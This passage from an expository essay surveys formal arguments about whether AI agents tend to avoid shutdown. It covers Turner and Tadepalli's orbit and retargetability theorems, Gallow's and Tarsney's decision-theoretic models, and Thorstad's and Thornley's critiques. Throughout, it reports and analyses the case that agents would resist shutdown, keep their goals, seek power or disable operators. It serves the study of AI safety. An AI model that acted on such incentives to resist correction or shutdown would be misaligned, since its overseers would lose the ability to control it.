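With discounting, shutdown is optimal in twice as many reward shuffles as going to the room, because a low reward in the corridor makes the room less worthwhile. Without discounting, the two choices are optimal equally often. Swapping the rewards of Off and the room still reverses an average-optimal agent's preference, but a discounting agent's choice also depends on the reward it receives in the corridor.

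The proposition is more useful when an action removes options and leaves everything else the same. In Turner's example on AXRP, a shopper can phone a friend to ask for a lift or to say "I hate you, get out of my life". The insult leaves the shopper with the same options except the friend's help. Turner calls the requirement "pretty delicate", since the theorem does not apply unless one part of the environment fits exactly into the other.

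### From one half to three quarters

The swap argument guarantees only that at least half of each orbit favours avoiding shutdown or is indifferent. The majority in the building example was larger, at 21 to 7. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that having more possible swaps guarantees a larger majority.

Suppose an agent can shut down or settle in any of n other 1-cycles. If a reward function makes shutdown strictly best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any other 1-cycle gives a new reward function that makes shutdown suboptimal. The n possible swaps give n different reward functions, because each swap puts the highest reward on a different 1-cycle. Two different original reward functions cannot give the same new one, because we could identify the swap from the 1-cycle with the highest reward and undo it to recover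 the original.

So for every member of an orbit that makes shutdown strictly better, at least n others make avoiding it strictly better. Avoiding shutdown is therefore at least as good as shutting down for at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit. The three-branch environment has three 1-cycles besides Off, so the guaranteed share rises from one half to three quarters. The building also has three, and its count of 21 to 7 matches the minimum ratio of 3 to 1.

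The i.i.d. count gave the same fraction, n/(n + 1), but here it applies within the orbit of every reward function, however unevenly that function spreads its rewards. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

The bound also covers environments with several shutdown states. If there are k of them and at least n × k other 1-cycles, the ratio is at least n to 1. With five ways to stop and five ways to continue, as in the earlier Tic-Tac-Toe position, n is 1 and the guarantee is one half. Because n must be a whole number, the guarantee is still one half with two shutdown states and three alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli conjectured that the true ratio in such cases is at least 3 to 2.

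Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes both papers. It repeats the earlier conclusion that people could not count on switching off a misbehaving AI, and adds that an AI smarter than any human would prepare for an attempt to switch it off. This addition is an assumption about the AI's ability that is not in the theorems. The NeurIPS paper is more cautious and notes that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

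### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli also removed the requirement that the agent be optimal. Their theory covers any decision procedure that uses a parameter, such as a utility function, to select an outcome. Its results depend on how the selection changes when we shuffle the parameter.

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if the same shuffle makes it more likely to select from B than from A when applied to every parameter value for which it originally favoured A. Such a procedure is at least as likely to select from B as from A for most parameters, in the orbit sense.

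For a ratio of n to 1, a procedure needs n shuffles that satisfy three conditions. Each shuffle must move the choice from A to B, the procedure must accept each shuffled parameter, and different shuffles must never produce the same parameter. The proof is the counting argument from the previous subsection, with "selects from A" in place of "shutdown is best".

The paper's main illustration reduces Pac-Man to three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under four decision procedures. The maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility, and the minimiser picks the one with the lowest. A Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to its utility. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility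 of at least 3.

| Ghost, cherry, apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | above 0.999 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | above 0.999 | 1 |

The maximiser survives in four of the six cases, and so does the minimiser, which chooses the outcome with the lowest utility. The Boltzmann chooser is more likely to survive than to die in four cases. The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die in two cases and equally likely to do either in the other four.

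All four procedures depend only on the utilities of the available outcomes, not their names. If we swap the utilities of the ghost and the cherry, each procedure chooses the cherry with the same probability as it chose the ghost before. Turner and Tadepalli prove that every procedure with this property has the same tendency towards larger sets of outcomes. An agent can therefore favour survival in this statistical sense without being good at pursuing its goal.

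The parameter can be something other than a utility function. Suppose a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks the ghost if the number is 1 and a fruit otherwise. Exchanging 1 with any other number changes the choice from the ghost to a fruit, so the procedure is retargetable. Tarsney criticises the power-seeking theorems for assuming that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards, or that training has pushed them to do so. That criticism fits the MDP results better than the general theorem about retargetability.

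A procedure that always picks the ghost fails the test. Turner and Tadepalli call it "stubborn" because no shuffle of the parameter changes its choice. A procedure that picks an outcome at random passes trivially. With two fruits and one ghost, it picks survival with probability 2/3 under every parameter, so it never favours death and no shuffle has to reverse such a preference.

### Montezuma's Revenge

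Turner and Tadepalli then apply the definition to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. The player starts in a room with a key and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Their analysis is theoretical, and they don't train new agents.

The first case covers procedures that choose an opening move by its own reward. If we shuffle the rewards of the five actions, a maximiser picks something other than "down" at least four times as often as it picks "down". A simple learner behaves similarly. It spends 100 trials mostly repeating the best action it has found, but explores with probability ε, and afterwards it always takes the action it rates highest. The chance that it misses the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent when ε is 0.2.

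The theory predicts survival only when the shuffle moves rewards between the final outcomes the agent could reach. If every move except "down" kills the player, a procedure that is retargetable over actions will choose a fatal move under most settings, while one that is retargetable over final outcomes will usually choose "down" and keep the player alive.

For the second kind of choice, Turner and Tadepalli suppose that the reward depends only on what is on the screen at step 1,000. A player who leaves the first room can reach far more of these screens, because the room, score and inventory can all vary. If at least n times as many screens require leaving as do not, then at least n times as many members of each orbit favour leaving as favour staying. Turner and Tadepalli do not calculate n, but argue that it is large.

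Designers rarely assign a separate reward to every possible screen, so the analysis also covers a simpler reward that gives a fixed value to each key, sword, torch and amulet in the player's final inventory. This leaves only four numbers to shuffle. A player who stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing, while one who leaves can finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. Swapping the key's value with that of each other item gives three shuffles, so for positive values the ratio is at least 3 to 1 in favour of leaving.

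Whether a learning algorithm has this tendency depends on what it can discover. DQN, a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and never reached the first key. It would have received no reward during training whatever values we gave the items, so no shuffle of those values could have retargeted it away from the first room.

An algorithm that can explore three more rooms could also find a sword. If it learns to stay and take the key, Turner and Tadepalli infer that the key is worth more than the sword, and that swapping the two values would make it go for the sword instead. The example is slightly awkward because the player can also finish with both items. A perfect maximiser would then leave under any positive values, so the swap matters only for a learner that settles for one item.

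Constant rewards are an exception, because shuffling equal values changes nothing. If every item is worth zero, an agent that stays in the first room by default will still stay there after the shuffle. Turner and Tadepalli therefore exclude the all-zero reward from this part of the analysis.

They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for games with rare rewards, to be much more retargetable than DQN because it can find and return to more of the game. They speculate from this contrast that as reinforcement-learning algorithms improve, they will become more retargetable.

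## The case that agents favour open choices but not survival as such

In the terminal-state theorems, a switched-off agent can only stay in one state, while a running agent can settle in many. The philosophers Gallow and Tarsney have looked for the same tendency to avoid shutdown using decision theory, which needs neither an MDP nor a reward at every step. Each considers an agent whose goals are unknown and asks which choices those goals would probably make rational. They agree that such an agent tends to favour options that leave it more choices later. Gallow denies that this amounts to a tendency to survive, whereas Tarsney thinks that, with some idealisation, it does.

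### Desires over whole histories

Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are a function that assigns a number to each "world", meaning a complete history of the universe. In comments under a 2023 draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow explained that these worlds include ones in which Sia dies early or never exists. Humans can want to die or wish they had never been born, and so could Sia. Sia's goal can therefore be achieved when Sia is no longer running.

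Gallow also separates two claims that Bostrom conflates. The first is that survival, money or technology would be useful to most agents if they had it, and the second is that most agents would choose to pursue it. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many aims, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Thorstad draws the same distinction with a bank robbery, which would bring in useful money but conflict with other things Thorstad values. Gallow's theorems concern the second claim, about what agents would do.

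Gallow calls Sia's desires randomly sampled if they meet three conditions:

- Every world has the same expected value, μ.
- Each world is as likely to be worth μ + x or more as to be worth μ − x or less.
- Learning the value of some worlds gives no information about the value of the others.

The second condition rules out lopsided desires. Suppose each world is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. A world that Sia can have for certain is then better than a coin toss between two others 17.1 per cent of the time and worse only 9.9 per cent of the time. If the distribution were symmetric, the two figures would be equal.

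### Even odds between any two plans

Gallow's central theorem is that, in a one-off decision, random desires are exactly as likely to favour act A over act B as to favour B over A, whatever the acts and their risks.

To see why, we can subtract μ from the value of every world, so that the values are spread symmetrically around zero. The difference between the two acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of these values, so reversing the sign of every value reverses the sign of the difference. The three conditions make the reversed desires as likely as the original ones, so the agent is equally likely to prefer either act.

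When there are three or more acts, they need not be equally likely to be best, even if each is equally likely to beat any other one. Suppose the value of each world is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. One act leads to a known world, and two others each lead to one of two further worlds, decided by a coin toss. The expected utility of a coin toss is the average of two values, so it is less often very high or very low than the value of a single world. The certain act is best about 37 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 32 per cent.

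Gallow proves the general version for normally distributed desires, showing that Sia is more likely to choose an act the more it "leaves less up to chance". The measure is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities that the act gives to each world, which is 1 for a certain result and about 0.71 for a coin toss. The theorem assumes that no world could result from two different acts, which is true if each world includes Sia's choice.

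This bias need not favour survival. Gallow suggests that if Sia is novel and disruptive, keeping it alive may leave more to chance than shutting it down. Each act in such a decision also has a minimum probability of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of acts, so if accepting shutdown is one of three acts, Sia accepts with probability at least 25 per cent.

### More choices later

Sequential decisions give a stronger bias. In one of Gallow's examples, each day Sia can take the prize on offer or wait for the next day's, and the game ends when it takes one. Suppose there are ten prizes and Sia must take the last if it refuses the rest. A "resolute" agent chooses a complete plan at the start and keeps to it. Nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. A "sophisticated" agent predicts its own later choices first, so it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. If the ten values are independent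 draws from one distribution, both kinds of agent wait with probability 9/10.

The same reasoning supports a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can choose between a and b with its present desires, or first adopt new desires that will make it choose a. There are three possible histories: keep the desires and take a, keep them and take b, or change them and take a. If the three values are again independent draws from one distribution, each history is best a third of the time. Sia therefore keeps its desires with probability 2/3, and the bias arises because changing them removes the option of taking b.

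A reader of the draft asked whether an agent that preserves its goal must also preserve itself. Gallow replied that the bias is only against changing desires, and that an agent that dies has not changed its desires, although it has not retained them either. Still, if people want to shut Sia down in order to rewrite its desires, Gallow's result gives some reason to expect Sia to resist being shut down.

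### Why survival drops out

The bias towards later choices would be a bias towards survival if staying alive always left more choices than dying. Gallow's counterexample is a game of Russian roulette in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger. Pulling the trigger carries a 1 in 6 chance of death, but if Sia survives, it faces the same choice again.

Suppose the game allows at most two pulls. Sia then has three plans: take the safe option at once, pull once and then stop, or pull twice. Gallow treats a resolute agent as equally likely to choose any plan, which makes the probability of pulling the trigger at the start 2/3. We can also give the five possible histories independent, normally distributed values and let Sia choose again after the first pull:

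| History | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sia takes the safe option at once |
| 2 | Sia dies on the first pull |
| 3 | Sia survives one pull and stops |
| 4 | Sia survives one pull and dies on the second |
| 5 | Sia survives both pulls |

Playing at the start is worth 1/6 of the value of history 2, plus 5/6 of either the value of history 3 or the expected value of a second pull, whichever is higher. This exceeds the value of history 1 for about 64 per cent of random desires, compared with exactly 50 per cent if the rules allowed only one pull. So the chance of a further decision makes Sia more likely to risk its life, although only the safe option guarantees survival.

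The example assumes that death is, on average, no worse than any other history. Someone might object that few real goals fit this assumption. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) replies to Gallow that if a goal requires a period of continued operation, an earlier shutdown makes it less likely to be achieved, however goals are distributed. This is Russell's coffee argument with its condition made explicit. Gallow's space of desires also includes goals that can be achieved without Sia, and Clark accepts that knowing the direction of the effect but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

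A different objection concerns the even-odds theorem. In the discussion under *Instrumental Convergence?*, a commenter imagined an agent with a million steps to change the world, and argued that most random goals would lead it to acquire technology and resources early. Gallow answered that there are two opposing biases, because more plans begin with moves that open up choices, but those plans also leave more to chance. Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger in this case. The commenter then compared a plan of a million small changes with a plan that spends its first step on better technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Each is equally likely to be the better of the two, but the best of all plans could nearly always begin with the technology. The commenter also proposed a version with no chance and the same number of actions on either route, so that neither bias would apply.

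The commenter is right that the theorem about pairs does not determine what the agent does first. In the earlier building example, Off is equally likely to be better or worse than each of the other three endings when compared one at a time, yet avoiding Off is best three times out of four.

Gallow concludes that we should not give "better than even odds" to Sia promoting its own survival. The theorems support this conclusion when we do not know which decision Sia faces, but they do not show that the odds are even in any particular decision with several plans on each side. Gallow does not assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, because there seems to be no natural way to distribute them. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, fix the environment and vary the goals.

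### Survival as a wider set of lotteries

Tarsney models a decision as a tree that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over those outcomes, and an agent's position in the tree determines which lotteries it can bring about. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random, under weaker assumptions than Gallow's. Tarsney assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, that no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and that the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others, but not that the utilities are independent.

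A convergent instrumental goal, for Tarsney, is a ranking of positions that predicts what such an agent does when it has to choose between two of them. The prediction has to hold under every distribution that meets the three conditions, and it can have three strengths:

- **Weak:** the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- **Strict:** the agent is more likely to choose it.
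- **Absolute:** the agent chooses it with probability 1.

An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways. The last two resemble the MDP condition that one set contains a copy of another.

| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
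| Interiority | The same, with room to go beyond the other's lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Such a copy, with room beyond it in every direction | Strict |

Inclusion works because an agent loses nothing by moving to the larger set. For each additional lottery, some utility function makes it strictly better than everything in the smaller set, and so do all sufficiently similar functions. Together these functions have positive probability, and the agent breaks ties at random, so it chooses the larger set more than half the time. With interiority, every agent gains, because it can improve on its favourite lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

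Permuted inclusion is weaker because an extra option can be useless. Suppose going up gives outcomes x, y and z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping x and y turns the lottery from going up into the first of these two, so going down confers more power. But the agent goes up if it prefers x to y and down if it prefers y to x, and the two preferences are equally likely.

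Tarsney applies inclusion to survival. A dead agent's only strategy is to do nothing, so it has only one lottery. If a living agent could obtain the same lottery by doing nothing, survival makes that lottery available and usually others too.

Suppose an operator is about to switch off a robot in a building that will become a school, a clinic or a warehouse. If the robot is switched off, the three uses are equally likely. If it stays on, it can raise the probability of any one use to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three uses, the robot's expected utility is 0.5 if it is switched off and 0.625 if it stays on. Any robot that prefers some uses to others gains from staying on, whichever uses it prefers. A robot with the utilities above would accept a risk of up to 20 per cent of ending up with its worst outcome for the chance to stay on.

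Tarsney describes the assumption behind this as "a modicum of idealization", but the idealization is large when somebody is trying to switch the agent off. Refusing shutdown is an action, and it may provoke the kind of retaliation that Zador described. The living agent may then be unable to get the lottery it would have had by accepting. Tarsney also allows that an agent may be averse to seeking power for its own sake, in which case no goal is absolutely convergent. Without information about the agent, however, Tarsney sees no reason to expect this aversion more than an attraction to power, so the weaker tendencies could remain.

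### Why no ranking covers every choice

The four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked, and Tarsney proves that no better definition could rank them all. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the others.

An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the other nine a utility of 1. It prefers the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1, compared with 11/12 in the second. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. It prefers the second position, where its expected utility is 1/4, compared with 1/9 in the first. Both patterns treat the outcomes symmetrically, and distributions that meet all of Tarsney's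 conditions can approximate either pattern arbitrarily closely. So whichever position a ranking puts first, some permitted distribution makes the agent almost certain to choose the other. Therefore, no complete ranking of positions can be even weakly convergent.

This limits what Tarsney's theory can predict about survival. Suppose the robot could rule out an outcome just before being switched off, but could promote one only by staying on. Easy-to-please robots would then accept shutdown, and hard-to-please ones would avoid it. We would need to know something about how the robot acquired its goals to say which was more likely.

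The theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position has a higher expected utility than absolute power, whatever the agent's goals. Expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If utilities range from 0 to 1, an agent that can bring about its best outcome, worth 1, with probability 0.95 has an expected utility of at least 0.95.

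Whether the agent tries to gain such power still depends on what it could have without trying. If a failed attempt would leave it with 0, it needs a success rate of about 53 per cent when its ordinary prospects are worth 0.5, and about 95 per cent when they are worth 0.9. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to reveal little about agents in a world like the present one, where nobody comes close to absolute power and seeking power is risky.

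Even an agent with near-absolute power would value survival only as a means. An agent that could bring about any outcome would switch itself off if its goal ranked being switched off highest. Tarsney adds that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, so failing to find a higher probability is not very reassuring.

### What death leaves behind

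The three accounts represent death differently. Turner and colleagues treat it as a single state and contrast "live and keep some options open" with "die and keep no options open". Gallow allows as many histories after Sia's death as after its survival, each with its own value. Tarsney allows many outcomes after death, but the dead agent has only one lottery over them.

Suppose now that the robot in the building, when it has influence, can choose the building's use outright. The table shows how much these assumptions change the share of random goals that favour staying on, with normally distributed values. In the first column, Off has a single value, as in the terminal-state theorems. In the second, each use has an independent value with the robot on and another with it off, in line with Gallow's conditions. In the third, only the building's use counts, as in the application of Tarsney's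 theory to survival.

| Who decides the building's use | One value for Off | A value for each history | Only the use counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot if it stays on, chance if it is off | 75% | 81% | 100% |
| Chance in both cases | 50% | 50% | Indifferent |
| The robot in both cases, because it can decide before it is switched off | 75% | 50% | Indifferent |
| The robot if it accepts shutdown, chance if it stays on | 50% | 19% | 0% |

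All three assumptions favour survival in the first row, where the robot loses its influence if it is switched off. Gallow's conditions give a higher figure than the single off state, because the average of three values is less often extreme than one value. In the second row, the number of futures open to a living robot makes no difference, because the robot cannot choose among them.

In the third row, the terminal-state count gives a different result from the other two. A robot that can decide the building's use before being switched off has lost no influence over that use. The count still favours survival because the model has a single off state, whether the robot leaves behind a school or a warehouse. If a modeller split Off into three states, the figure would fall to 50 per cent. In the last row, the operator lets the robot choose the building's use in return for accepting shutdown, so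 a robot that prefers open choices would prefer to be switched off.

The second and third columns differ because of one assumption. Under Gallow's conditions, the value of a school with the robot on is independent of the value of a school with it off, whereas in the third column the two values are equal. If their correlation is one half, 87.5 per cent of goals favour staying on in the first row. Commenters on Gallow's draft objected to independence because they thought similar worlds should have similar values. Making that change here strengthens the tendency to survive. Gallow replied to a related challenge that the chosen distribution was the most natural one available, and asked critics to suggest a better one.

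The tendency to stay on also weakens if the robot's goal depends mostly on whether it is running and only slightly on what happens to the building. All the histories in which it stays on then have similar values, as do all those in which it is off, so the robot gains little from being able to choose the building's use. The figure in the first row falls towards 50 per cent, because a random goal is as likely to favour being off as being on.

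## The case that counting reward functions predicts little about an agent

The theorems so far describe agents whose goals are drawn at random or are shuffles of one another, but nobody builds agents that way. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but, for this reason, doubts that it predicts much. Even if most shuffles of a reward function favour avoiding shutdown, an actual agent's chance of avoiding it may be quite different.

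### Useful means and pursued means

Like Gallow, Thorstad distinguishes Goal Realization, the claim that a means such as survival would be useful for many goals, from Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents are likely to pursue that means. Thorstad notes that many authors since Bostrom state only Goal Realization, then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows.

Goal Realization may not predict what an agent will do, because it considers one goal at a time and an agent can have many, as in Thorstad's example of the bank robbery.

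Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines the usual argument for self-preservation in the same way. It has three steps:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent would be more likely to achieve its goal if it preserved itself.
2. So agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. So they are likely to avoid shutdown.

Step 2 does not follow if the agent also has goals that conflict with staying on, such as respecting what people want. To repair the argument, its defenders would have to show that self-preservation helps with whole sets of goals and specify how an agent weighs one goal against another. The weights matter, as with Russell's coffee robot, where a penalty of 0.09 outweighed the gain of just under 0.086 from disabling the operator.

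*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) replies to this kind of scepticism that even a slightly lower risk of destruction helps with many goals, and that an agent need not give up much to achieve it. If the coffee robot could get the same 0.086 by locking a door, and this set its other goals back by 0.01, it would lock the door. Having several goals therefore doesn't remove the incentive to survive, but it makes the agent's choice depend on how much it must give up to survive.

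The argument from several goals also works better against Bostrom than against Turner and colleagues, whose theorems cover every reward function over the states of an environment. A single reward function can combine any number of goals, including respect for the operator. However, the theorems do not show how often the combined goals of actual agents favour shutdown.

Some goals also change how an agent responds when a person asks it to shut down. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when told to. The request is also evidence that something is going wrong, because people are more likely to make it then. Suppose an agent values continuing at 1, shutdown at 0 and a catastrophe at −100, and thinks that continuing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Before any request, it prefers to continue. If people ask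 for shutdown 90 per cent of the time when a catastrophe is coming and 1 per cent of the time otherwise, a request raises the agent's estimate of that chance to about 8 per cent, which makes shutdown much better than continuing. An agent that didn't mind catastrophes would still continue, so the response to a request also depends on what the agent values.

### One agent and its shuffles

Thorstad's main objection to the theorems concerns the shuffling. Thorstad returns to the environment in which an agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down, and gives its eight states the values (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1). The table shows what these values mean and two of the reward functions we get by swapping Off's reward with another state's. The last row gives the best choice for an average-optimal agent.

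| State | Original | Off and right B swapped | Off and left A swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Left A | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Left B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Start and the two entry states | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice | Shut down | Right room | Left room |

The full orbit has 1,680 members. For an average-optimal agent, shutdown is strictly best in 321 of them and ties for best in 149. In the other 1,210 (72 per cent), some way of staying on is strictly better. This agrees with the theorem, which guarantees a ratio of at least 3 to 1.

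The agent in the first column nevertheless shuts down every time, because it maximises its own rewards and the other 1,679 members of the orbit have no effect on what it does. Thorstad therefore calls the shuffles "motivationally inert".

The objection still applies if the agent is unsure what its rewards are. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad points out that such an agent weights each possible reward function by how likely it thinks that function is. If it gives the first column a probability of 90 per cent and the second 10 per cent, it expects 2.8 per step from Off and at most 2 from anything else, so it shuts down. This calculation already includes every shuffle the agent considers possible, so the number of other shuffles in the orbit doesn't affect its choice.

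A defender of the theorems could say that they are about the process that produced the agent. On this reading, an agent that favours shutdown does so by luck, because a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it one of the shuffled reward functions. If we built many such agents, we should then expect most of them to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad answers with an example about an old lady who needs help crossing the street. Thorstad values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives a person who likes robbing old ladies and hates helping them, but Thorstad could not easily have become that person. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions, and a crime is the best choice in 18 of them. With 99 possible crimes, a crime would be the best choice in 99 per cent of assignments.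 Yet a longer list of crimes hardly makes Thorstad more likely to commit one.

The example shows that counting arrangements can be a very poor guide to what someone values, but only because we know a lot about how people acquire their values. We would need similar knowledge about an artificial agent to conclude that it could not easily have had the shuffled rewards. Thorstad acknowledges that Turner and colleagues' model does not include learning or training, which makes the claim about luck hard to assess.

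Thorstad's reply is also strongest when the alternatives to shutdown are terrible. If every way of staying on involves grievous harm to people, an agent with even moderately good values will prefer to be off. But an agent with good values may have a reason to stay on when it could do useful work, much as a doctor would rather not retire during an epidemic. The example therefore gives more reason to doubt that agents will behave catastrophically than to doubt that they will preserve themselves in ordinary cases.

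### The prior that would restore the inference

Thorstad rejects the inference from "most reward functions in this orbit favour avoiding shutdown" and "this agent's reward function is in the orbit" to "this agent will probably avoid shutdown". The inference lacks a premise about how likely each reward function in the orbit is. Similarly, most rearrangements of the digits in a telephone number reach the wrong person, but a caller who has looked up the number usually reaches the right one.

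The simplest premise that would work is a symmetric prior, a probability distribution that stays the same when we swap the rewards of any two states. Under such a prior, every member of an orbit is equally likely. If we knew only the orbit of Thorstad's agent, we should therefore be 72 per cent confident that it strictly prefers some way of staying on. I.i.d. rewards have this symmetry, and so do Tarsney's randomly generated goals, which are meant to represent ignorance about what an agent wants.

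A weaker premise is enough for many purposes. Suppose there are n other 1-cycles besides shutdown. By Turner and Tadepalli's counting argument, each reward function that makes shutdown strictly best then has n swapped versions of its own that make avoiding it strictly better. Suppose also that each swapped version is at least c times as likely as its original. Adding up the probabilities gives

P(avoiding shutdown is strictly better) ≥ n × c × P(shutdown is strictly best).

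The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the probability that shutdown is strictly best is at most 1/(1 + nc). The table gives this upper limit for several values.

| Likelihood of each swapped version relative to the original (c) | 3 alternatives | 100 alternatives | 10,000 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1/10 | 77% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 99.7% | 91% | 9% |

If a shutdown-favouring reward function had 10,000 swapped versions, avoiding shutdown would thus still be the likely result even if designers were a thousand times more likely to produce the original than any one of those versions. This is the strongest argument for counting reward functions, because it allows for designers who are quite skilful.

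But the argument works only if c stays the same as the number of alternatives, n, grows. In Thorstad's example, c falls as n rises, and nc stays the same. A person who has learned not to harm strangers is unlikely to commit any of the crimes, and dividing "crime" into 99 kinds only divides the same small probability into smaller pieces. The disagreement is therefore about whether each additional way of staying on gives an agent a separate chance of having a goal that favours it. Thorstad makes the same objection to a later result on trained agents, which treats all reward functions that fit the training data as equally likely.

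Turner and colleagues already recognised much of this in their NeurIPS paper. They compare the members of an orbit to voters, and they note in a footnote that giving each member one vote is a choice, because designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. In their discussion, they say that without prior information we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking when the conditions of their theorems hold. They add that we do have prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. So they do not claim that the theorems alone give the probability that an actual agent will avoid shutdown.

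### Whether safe rewards are hard to specify

Turner and colleagues also reply that designers may try to specify a safe member of the orbit and fail. If this happens often, the shuffled reward functions are real possibilities and counting them becomes more informative. Thorstad objects that the difficulty of specifying a safe one "must be argued for, not assumed".

The orbit theorem does not show that either safe or unsafe reward functions are harder to write down, because the same swap that turns a safe one into an unsafe one also turns the unsafe one back. In the environment with two rooms, safe reward functions are easy to find because the designer only has to give Off the highest reward.

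But such an agent shuts down at once and does no work. A designer wants an agent that works until its operator asks it to stop. Suppose the states also record whether the operator has asked, and working gives a reward of 1 per step. If being off after a request gives 0.6 per step, an average-optimal agent does better by preventing the request, and if it gives 1.2, the agent does better by provoking one. Unless the two rewards are exactly equal, the agent has a reason to do one or the other.

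The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result of this kind. In Thornley's model, an agent can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone or press it. Given six assumptions, the agent will prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens next, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's wishes would care about interfering, particularly once someone had asked it to shut down.

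In the example, the designer could include that concern by giving a reward below 0.6 for working after blocking a request. The rewards no longer have to be exactly equal, but the lower reward has to apply to every way of blocking a request, from locking a door to distracting the operator. Suppose there are 100 ways and the designer has a 99 per cent chance of handling each correctly. If the mistakes are independent, the designer gets all 100 right only 37 per cent of the time. If the agent instead learns one general rule against blocking requests, and that rule is equally reliable, it gets all 100 right 99 per cent of the time. So the reply again depends on whether errors arise separately for each outcome.

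Without relying on orbits, two recent papers support the claim that good objectives are hard to specify. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent whose values match human values on all but a limited share of the possible states of the world. It proves that if humans rate no state as perfect and do not rate all states equally, a single wrong value is enough to allow a catastrophe, meaning that a powerful optimiser would bring about the state that humans rate lowest.

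One example is a railway junction with two trains and four possible switch settings. Humans value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. An agent that agrees on the first three values but values the crash at 1 will cause the crash.

The theorem shows that such an error is possible, but not how likely it is. If we pick one of the four settings at random and replace its value with a random number between 0 and 1, the crash becomes the agent's favourite only 2.5 per cent of the time, because the error has to affect the crash (probability 1/4) and the new value has to be above 0.9 (probability 1/10). A larger world could contain many more opportunities for such an error, but we would again need to know whether the errors were independent to work out how many.

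Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a stronger claim in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which studies objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. In their model, the designer's true preferences are too complex to write down in full, and the agent maximises a stand-in. They measure how many bits of information the stand-in contains about the true preferences. A million-bit message from the designer to the agent can convey at most a million bits of this information.

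They compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes is useless but fairly harmless, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. An agent that understands its environment very well but pursues an unrelated objective may rearrange the world into something people would hate. They prove that if the second agent does much worse than the first, and some further conditions hold, the designer would have to provide a prohibitive amount of information to avoid catastrophe. The alternative is to limit the agent's capabilities.

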